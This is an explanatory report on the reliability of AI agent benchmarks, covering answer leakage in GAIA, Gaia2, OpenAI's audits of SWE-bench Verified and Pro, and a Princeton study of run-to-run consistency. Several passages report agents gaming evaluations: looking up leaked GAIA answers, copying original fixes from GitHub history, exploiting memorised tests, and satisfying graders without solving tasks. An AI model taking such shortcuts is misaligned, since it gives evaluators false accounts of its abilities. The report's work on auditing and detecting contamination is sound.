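The annotators had tried to choose answers that did not appear in plain text online, but publishing the validation set put 165 of them there. An agent that gets stuck may search for the exact wording of the question. The results can include the dataset, a copy in another project, or the GAIA paper, which prints the clinical trial question next to its answer. The GAIA team asks people not to repost the validation set or train models on it. It has also closed the leaderboard for those questions because it was "no longer informative".

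The test answers are private, so an agent cannot look up an official answer key. But the test questions are public, so developers can study them in advance and anyone can work out the answers and post them. Teams must submit their agents' answers, but a record of the agent's reasoning is optional, and the maintainers cannot tell from the answers alone how an agent reached them. CustomGPT.ai says it blocked access to the benchmark's datasets and made its agent use live tools before giving any answer.

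One way to check for leaked answers is to change the questions slightly. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior as Code*, created 378 variants of the public questions. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 76.4% on the originals and 59.5% on the variants. Leaked answers could explain part of the 17-point drop, but so could errors in the new answer key, which another agent, Co-Sight, wrote and people checked only in part. One version of Co-Sight scored 87% on the private test set. If the key had the same 13% error rate, an agent equally good at both sets would score about 66% on the variants, so errors in the key could account for about 10 of the 17 points.

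### One company's audit of its own runs

A more direct check is to search the records of an agent's runs for pages that contain the answers. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, July 2026) reports such an audit of Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. This is a vendor's study of its own product, though it corrects the company's earlier claim downwards.

The company had reported 77.6% on the 165 public questions. When it regraded all 803 of its stored runs, it found that the score combined results counted in different ways. The Level 1 result came from the best of three attempts, and the Level 3 result drew on more than one series of runs. Counting one attempt per question reduced the score to 75.2%, or 124 correct answers. That moved Leni from just above to just below Genspark, a rival agent at about 75.4%, although Dastidar notes that the two are statistically indistinguishable.

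Dastidar then searched the runs for the web addresses of pages known to contain GAIA material. These addresses appeared in 25 of the 803 runs, almost always in search results that the agent had not opened. Seven of the 25 runs counted towards the 75.2%, and the agent had answered correctly in all seven. Treating those seven answers as wrong gives a more cautious score of 70.9%.

The seven correct answers are weak evidence of copying, because at its accuracy on the other questions the agent would have got all seven right about one time in eight. But the search covered only known addresses, so it would have missed an answer posted on an unfamiliar forum. It also could not detect answers that the underlying models had seen in training.

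Dastidar also looked for benchmark questions in 30,104 messages that users had sent to Leni, because the company trains small models on such data. Four messages closely matched benchmark questions, including two from GAIA, and all four came from internal testing sessions. The company says it excludes internal test accounts from its training data. Without such a rule, testing a product on GAIA could put GAIA questions into the training data for the product's next version.

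### What a checklist found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues published a checklist for agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025) and applied it to ten benchmarks. GAIA met 15 of the 25 requirements that applied to it. It did well on answer format and grading because its questions state the required form of the answer and the answers are hard to guess.

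Most of the problems concern how people run the test and report the results. GAIA does not specify tool versions or how often an agent may use an online service. It has no standard test software, so one team may rerun a question after a website fails while another counts it as wrong. In two of Leni's runs on the 53 public Level 1 questions, technical faults left three or four questions unanswered, which may have lowered the scores by up to 6 to 8 percentage points.

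Zhu and colleagues also criticise GAIA for lacking measures against contamination, a plan for updating the questions, tests of statistical significance and guidance on how to interpret scores affected by known flaws. Mialon and colleagues had expected GAIA to decay as answers leaked and web pages disappeared, and they suggested replacing broken questions every year. The checklist requires a plan, however, and the GAIA paper contains only this suggestion.

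The checklist seems too lenient on GAIA in two places. It lists agents as having no access to the answers, which is true of the official test key but not of the validation set. It also describes GAIA's environment as static, although the agents use the live web, and it marks down OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, for relying on live web pages. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld Chrome tasks that Zhu and colleagues examined, lowering one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points. GAIA's questions often name a date or a page version to guard against such changes, but that does not help if the page disappears.

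### How general is a "general assistant"?

Mialon and colleagues wrote that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research, and the best agents now match the human score. The questions require an agent to find facts in several places, read files and calculate a result, which is a useful part of an assistant's work. Answering them correctly is good evidence that an agent can do this when the request is precise and has one correct answer.

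GAIA also leaves out some common requests to assistants. It cannot include drafting a letter or suggesting a holiday, because these have no single correct answer. It excludes moving a meeting because its agents only have to click through websites, not book meetings, upload files or post comments. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users give fewer details than GAIA's questions do, and that a helpful assistant would then cite its sources or choose the most reliable one. All the questions are in English, so the scores provide little evidence about how well an agent works in other languages.

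People invented the tasks for both GAIA and its successor rather than sampling them from real users' requests, so the share of tasks an agent passes does not estimate the share of real requests it would handle.

### Gaia2: a simulated phone that changes during the task

Meta announced GAIA's successor, Gaia2, in *ARE* (September 2025), a paper on the software that runs it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the full benchmark. The agent works on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and cabs. The benchmark has 800 tasks written by people and another 320 that add random faults or make the agent work through other agents.

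GAIA tasks don't depend on when or how quickly the agent acts. In Gaia2, time passes while the model generates text, and messages can arrive before it finishes. One task is to arrange a property viewing with a friend and update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In another, the agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Some requests are contradictory or unclear, and the agent should ask the user to clarify.

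The grader checks every action that changes something, such as sending a message or booking a cab, against a reference solution. The agent can read any amount without penalty, but it must carry out all the required actions, in a valid order and on time. The grader checks fixed details for an exact match and uses a language model to judge free text. Froger and colleagues tested the grader on 450 runs that people had marked, and its verdicts matched theirs 98% of the time.

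The published results cover older models. In June 2026 Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* contained only results that Meta itself had submitted in September 2025. They are still useful for comparing different abilities of the same model:

| Model | Search | Carrying out actions | Unclear requests | Adapting to changes | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 79.6% | 69.2% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
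| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.8% | 57.9% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 39.2% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| Grok-4 | 57.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were within 2.3 points of one another on search, but their scores for carrying out actions ranged from 8.8% to 57.9%. The search tasks are the most similar to GAIA's, though they use the phone's data instead of the web. A buyer who compared these three models on search alone would have missed a large difference in how well they could update contacts or manage a calendar.

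GPT-5 scored zero on the tasks with time limits mainly because it was slow. When Froger and colleagues did not count the time the models spent producing text, GPT-5's score rose to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. An agent's success on urgent tasks therefore depends partly on how fast the provider's servers run the model.

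## OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It found faults in many tasks and signs that models had seen the answers. The company then recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. In July it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation.

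### 138 tasks that o3 could not solve consistently

OpenAI audited the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention. The remaining seven had various other faults.

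The tests for the task pylint-4551 require a function name that does not appear in the issue. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of the code's structure. A user wanted pyreverse to read type hints, the notes in Python code that declare, for example, that a value is a string. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. If an agent adds the feature but gives its function another name, the test file stops with an import error before it has checked anything, and the agent fails the task.

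The hidden tests for sympy-18199 cover three issues, but the agent receives the report of only one. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for every x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both multiples of 17. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues with the function. In OpenAI's runs, models often corrected the missing root but failed the tests for the other two issues.

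### Estimates from 5% to 23%

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

In June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain identified 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, a rate of 35%. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. The figure rose to 10% when they included tasks that only one or two of the entries solved.

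The two audits covered different sets of hard tasks, and their reviewers may have applied different standards. A reviewer who knows a project's conventions may see only one sensible fix where an outsider sees several. Brand and Denain say giving more weight to such conventions would bring their estimate closer to 5%. But OpenAI's reviewers examined more than three times as many tasks, with at least six people on each, so 16% is the better-supported minimum.

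Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, later checked all 500 tasks by having two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare each issue with its fail-to-pass tests. They counted a task as too strict only if both models classified its tests as ones that would reject some reasonable, correct fix. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. To check the method, they applied it to tasks that earlier evidence had marked as too strict or as fair. It caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Correcting for these errors leaves the estimate at 22% to 23%, because they almost cancel out. However, the check used clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

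Strict tests lower agents' scores. On average, the top thirty leaderboard entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To find out how many failures were undeserved, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests wherever they required something the issue didn't specify. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, each of the thirty entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. The real gain is probably smaller, because a looser test can also pass a wrong patch. When the model was made to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

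The newest models pass many of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called faulty. Claude Mythos 5 fails only about 23 tasks in the whole benchmark, so it must pass at least about 59 of the 82.

### What three models remembered

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorisation in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name "around 4.1 or 4.2", and its stated reason for adding the parameter was that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

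To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5 could adjust its approach based on what had worked. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the answer contained. In the cases with the strongest signs of contamination, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples it published, one for each model.

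Gemini 3 Flash produced the clearest example. Given only the task ID django-11099, it wrote out details of the issue and the gold patch that it could not have worked out from the ID, including the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

OpenAI's example for GPT-5.2 was django-11451, the login task described earlier. Given part of the issue's title and the task number, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the two lines that the fix adds. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines at the top of the function, where they break email logins. The issue also suggests the change, so GPT-5.2 may have remembered the issue rather than the fix.

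Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them from astropy-13236, a task from an astronomy library. The gold patch only deletes code, so the quoted lines were in the old version of the file, which every agent receives at the start of the task. The question had also described the behaviour that the fix removed. The file was clearly in Claude's training data, but this example is weaker evidence that the fix was too.

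These results show that all three models had encountered at least some of the benchmark's material, but not how often memory turns a failure into a pass. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce, and an agent working on a task does not get 15 turns of prompting from GPT-5, which had access to the answer. The django-14725 case comes closest to showing that memory produced a pass, because the remembered detail appears in the reasoning behind a successful patch. Knowledge of Django's release notes would also help an agent with real work on Django, but not with a company's private code.

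### How many points exposure adds

If GPT-5.2 solved the 31 near-impossible tasks only because of memory, then memory added at least 6.2 points to its overall score. Memory may also have helped on other tasks, and some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses.

The leaderboard data show little sign of a large effect, since the top ten agents did not do detectably better on older tasks. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.069 (95% confidence interval −0.148 to +0.012) between the year of a fix and the share of the top ten agents that solved the task. This is a weak test, because most of the fixes date from before 2023 and nearly all the leading models trained on data from 2024 or later, so the newer tasks were exposed as well. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. The models were right 76% of the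 time on Verified and 53% on projects they had not seen.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect directly by separating exposed tasks from unexposed ones. They first tested whether a model had trained on a project by checking if it could complete distinctive fragments of the project's code. They then counted a task as exposed if its fix was still in the project's code at the end of the model's training period. For the Claude 4 models, 174 of the 500 tasks counted as unexposed. The top ten entries scored 5% to 12% lower, in relative terms, on the unexposed tasks than on the full set.

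Part of this drop occurs because the unexposed tasks are harder. Reviewers had estimated that 14% of them would take one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. The best entry, from TRAE, scored 78.8% on all the tasks and 74.7% on the unexposed ones. If it had passed tasks at its usual rate for each level of difficulty, the harder mix would have lowered its score to 76.3%, leaving 1.6 points that exposure could explain. The same calculation leaves about 5 points for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the largest drop. With so few unexposed tasks, the margin of error is 5 to 6 points, so neither remaining difference is clearly different from zero.

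Wu and colleagues emphasise the one-to-four-hour tasks, on which all ten entries did at least 20% worse without exposure. But at most 25 of these tasks were unexposed. TRAE solved 9 of the 25, and at its usual rate it would have solved about 11. The method could also understate the effect, since a model may have trained on an older version of a project that contained a fix the developers later rewrote.

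All of these entries date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic has checked a newer model of its own, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card, the model's SWE-bench results held up after Anthropic removed tasks that showed signs of memorisation.

The evidence suggests that exposure adds a few points to the best scores on Verified. That would not explain the rise from 33% to over 95% since 2024, but it is more than enough to change the ranking of agents with similar scores.

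### Tests that accept wrong patches

Tests can also be too weak. The task seaborn-3010 concerns a function in a Python charting library that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. A user reported that it could not handle missing data. The original test uses data with values missing from both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but the function still failed when values were missing only from x.

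In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran these on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. The team found insufficient tests in 26 Verified tasks (5.2%). Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

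They also found a fault in the grading software, which reads the results of each test from a log. It misread test names that ran over more than one line, which affected the records for 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting the fault exposed another group of wrong patches. In total, 169 patches on the December 2024 leaderboard had passed when they should have failed. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents, but the scores changed little. The leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the agent that had been second.

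Later work with harder tests found a much larger effect. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote plausible but wrong patches and then added tests to catch them. Its tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top thirty entries. An agent that scores 75% would drop 15 points if it lost a fifth of its passes. Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable, however, because an added test can require something that isn't in the issue. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley reported that it was possible to satisfy the graders of agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

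Overly strict tests lower an agent's total score by rejecting correct solutions, while weak tests raise it by accepting incorrect ones, so the two errors partly offset each other. A buyer cannot assume that they cancel out, because they affect different tasks and do not affect every agent equally.

### SWE-bench Pro: recommended in February, rejected in July

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to avoid several of these problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 professional software projects. The 731 public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. They come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale AI expected these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code. It also had experts add missing details to unclear issues instead of discarding them.

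When OpenAI probed models for contamination on SWE-bench Pro in February, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also adopted the benchmark. It runs every model in the same simple scaffold to make the comparison fair, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review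 found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict or missed part of the requested feature, and some prompts were misleading or left out requirements.

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and retracted its recommendation. An agent that passed every sound task and no broken one would then score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least

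80.3 − 70 = 10.3 percentage points

from broken tasks, or about 75 tasks. The minimum is 7.7 points if 27.4% of the tasks are broken and 14.4 points if 34.1% are.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the review by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Even if the top model passed all of these tasks, at least 5.0 points of its score by the engineers' count, or 3.6 by the agents' count, would have to come from tasks with overly strict tests or missing or misleading instructions. Those faults should make a task harder to pass.

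Copying may explain part of this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the original solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost tasks were worth 15.6 points, although the model might have failed some of them on a second attempt even with access. This is far more than the estimated effect of memorisation on Verified, and the organisers could prevent this kind of copying by blocking internet access.

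OpenAI had an interest in the result. Its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 held the record of 80.3%, according to R&D World. But others reached similar conclusions. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and Scale AI itself later repaired or removed most of the public tasks.

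### Repaired tests and new ones

Scale AI released the repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that AI agents had flagged. The team removed 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. Most repairs corrected the grading set-up or added a requirement that the tests already enforced, so the number of repairs is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. When the engineers rewrote an instruction, another engineer who had not seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text. The team also blocked internet access during the test and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the software.

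One repaired task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. In some cases the agent had to use the name of the application's folder, so the agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task before the repair, which added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. All five systems in the comparison solved the repaired version.

Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of V2's tasks (99.4%). Its earlier failures had helped the team find faulty tasks, which probably raised its score somewhat. V2 also cannot prevent a model from remembering the original fixes, because they were public before the model's training ended. V2 hardly separates the best systems but still distinguishes weaker ones, especially on 51 hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini only 30.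 Dan and colleagues also suggest using V2 as a fixed set of tasks to detect new faults in a deployed agent.

In July OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) takes this approach, with engineers from the freelance network Toptal designing, building and checking every task. The agents work on unfamiliar codebases. New tasks have no published fix for a model to remember when they first appear, but they can still be unclear. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks (not the model DeepSWE-preview), and found underspecified prompts in 29 of its 113 tasks. Such prompts do not always lower scores. In the two cases the paper examines in detail, every agent's patch passed the official tests.

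Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel AI, also grades the quality of the code. Its "tasteful" solve rate includes a judge's score for taste and the design preferences listed for each task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results for July:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
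| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four on the basic measure and last on the stricter one. The stricter measure may be the better guide for a company whose engineers have to maintain the code, provided those engineers share the judge's preferences.

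## Repeated runs of GAIA questions as a test of reliability

An agent that answers 75% of GAIA's questions correctly may get a different 75% right the next time. Most leaderboard entries are single runs, which cannot show whether this happens. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks several times and measured how much the results varied. The Princeton University team also altered the tasks, asked the agents how confident they were and rated how much harm the agents' mistakes could do.

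### Two agents that both score 75%

Suppose agent A always passes the same three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B passes every task with probability 0.75, independently each time. A single run gives both a score of about 75%, but five runs separate them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 75% | 75% |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 75% | 0.75⁵ = 24% |
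| Tasks passed at least once | 75% | 1 − 0.25⁵ = 99.9% |

On GAIA's 165 public questions, A would be right every time on about 124 and B on about 39.

If a company gives an agent each task only once and uses whatever answer it gets, A and B are equally good. The difference matters when similar requests recur. A trial of agent A shows which kinds of task it fails, and the company can keep those for its staff. A trial of agent B shows much less, because B will still fail one time in four on a task it passed in the trial. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five. Customers with identical cases would then get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

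B is the better choice when someone can easily recognise a correct result. A programmer with good tests can rerun B until the tests pass, but would gain nothing by rerunning A. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. They consider an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably unacceptable for work that nobody checks, but it may be a useful coding assistant because a programmer reviews its work.

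### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It tested them on GAIA's 165 public questions and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. All the models used the same scaffold on a given benchmark.

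The paper specifies five runs per task, but some of the published τ-bench results seem to come from only three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 passes in 78 attempts, which is three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of passes out of 130 gives 79.5%.

The team set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but the results still varied between runs. One cause is that rounding errors in a model's calculations depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A company therefore cannot make an agent fully repeatable just by setting the temperature to zero.

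The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, the answers were in a folder the agents could open, some file paths contained the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to online copies of the answer key. The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. Such leaks can distort reliability scores as well as accuracy scores, because an agent that copies an answer will tend to give the same one every time.

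### Consistency across runs

For each task, let p be the share of runs that the agent passed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Passing four runs out of five gives a score of 0.36, and passing three gives 0.04. Agent A scores 1. Agent B would average 0.40 over five runs, and its score would approach 0.25 with more runs. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the error.

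The overall consistency score gives equal weight to consistency in outcomes, actions and resource use. Action consistency measures how similar two runs are in their mix of actions and in the order of those actions. Resource consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or number of calls divided by its average. A standard deviation of half the average gives e^(−0.5), or 0.61, which is GPT-5.5's resource score on GAIA. Its bills would therefore be hard to predict even for identical requests.

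### Robustness to reworded and disturbed tasks

Robustness is the agent's accuracy on disturbed tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8.

For one version of the test, GPT-4o rewrote each task in the style of a hurried user. A formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". An automatic filter removed very short rewrites, but some of the remaining ones may have lost details the agent needed, which would make the agent look less robust than it is.

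Other versions changed the format of dates and tool outputs, or simulated tool failures such as timeouts. Most agents scored close to 1 on both. The failure test was mild, though. It disrupted 20% of tool calls, but the paper's pseudocode then retries each disrupted call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2% of calls, end in an error that the agent has to deal with. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a long outage.

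### Confidence and the severity of failures

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The team derived three measures from these ratings:

- Calibration compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The team grouped answers by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged the gaps by group size and subtracted the result from 1. An agent that always states 90% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.7.
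- Discrimination uses every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. It is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident in the correct one. Random ratings would score about 0.5.
- The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

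An agent that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help users decide which answers to check.

To measure severity, GPT-4o read the records of the runs and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. It rated how serious each case was, and the team converted the ratings to weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

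1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. On GAIA, every model scored at least 0.99, so the score hardly separates them.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. It leaves out safety because a rare disaster would barely change an average.

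### Changes across model generations

The GAIA results below come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The τ-bench results come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and its pages for single agents, including *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
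|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.69 | 20.5% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 60.3% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

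Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on GAIA was 24 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its reliability was only slightly higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.78. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

The two scales are hard to compare, however. Claude 3 Haiku got about one GAIA question in eight right and still scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because it failed the same questions every time. The best GAIA score among all 15 models is 0.85. With so narrow a range, even a large practical improvement looks small. The separate measures for GAIA are more informative:

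| Model | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Both Gemini lines became clearly more consistent. GPT-5.5 did not, although it was right almost twice as often as GPT-5.2. Its consistency score of 0.60 is an average in which each question counts from 0 to 1, so it had mixed results on at least 40% of the questions. Most of its gain in overall reliability came from handling tool failures better. Princeton describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor, probably meaning GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, which the project tested separately.

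Rewording still lowers accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.88 means that it would answer about 70% of the casually worded questions correctly instead of 79%. If a company's staff word their questions as casually as GPT-4o did, the GAIA score would overestimate the agent's first-day performance by about nine points for this reason alone. On τ-bench, rewording did not lower GPT-5.5's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

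In all three pairs, the newer model had better calibration but worse discrimination, meaning that it estimated its overall success rate more accurately but was less able to pick out its own mistakes. When a correct answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash was compared with an incorrect one, the correct answer had the higher confidence rating only 57% of the time. A company that sent only low-confidence answers to a human checker would miss many errors.

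### Objections to the measures

Some variation between runs is harmless. An agent can find the same fact on two different websites, and people who want ideas for a campaign would rather not get the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out any measure that does not suit their purpose. Leaving out the comparison of actions would make little difference for the two newest models in the table. Gemini 3.5 Flash's consistency score on GAIA would rise from 0.75 to about 0.77, and GPT-5.5's would stay at about 0.61.

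Another objection is that a well-designed system can remove errors by repeating a task or checking the result. If agent B answered each question five times and the system took the majority verdict, it would be right about 90% of the time:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² = 0.90

Agent A would stay at 75%. The improvement costs five times as much and depends on the errors being independent. An agent also cannot safely issue a refund five times to find the most common amount. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so it does not show how much retries or checks would help the tested models. The same measures would work on a complete system that includes them.

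A sufficiently accurate agent would also be reliable without special effort. At 90% accuracy, outcome consistency cannot fall below (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and at 100% it must be 1. Rabanser and colleagues reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their reply holds for the models they tested, the best of which missed a fifth of the GAIA questions. The calculation also means that the measures are not fully independent of accuracy, although the paper describes them as independent.

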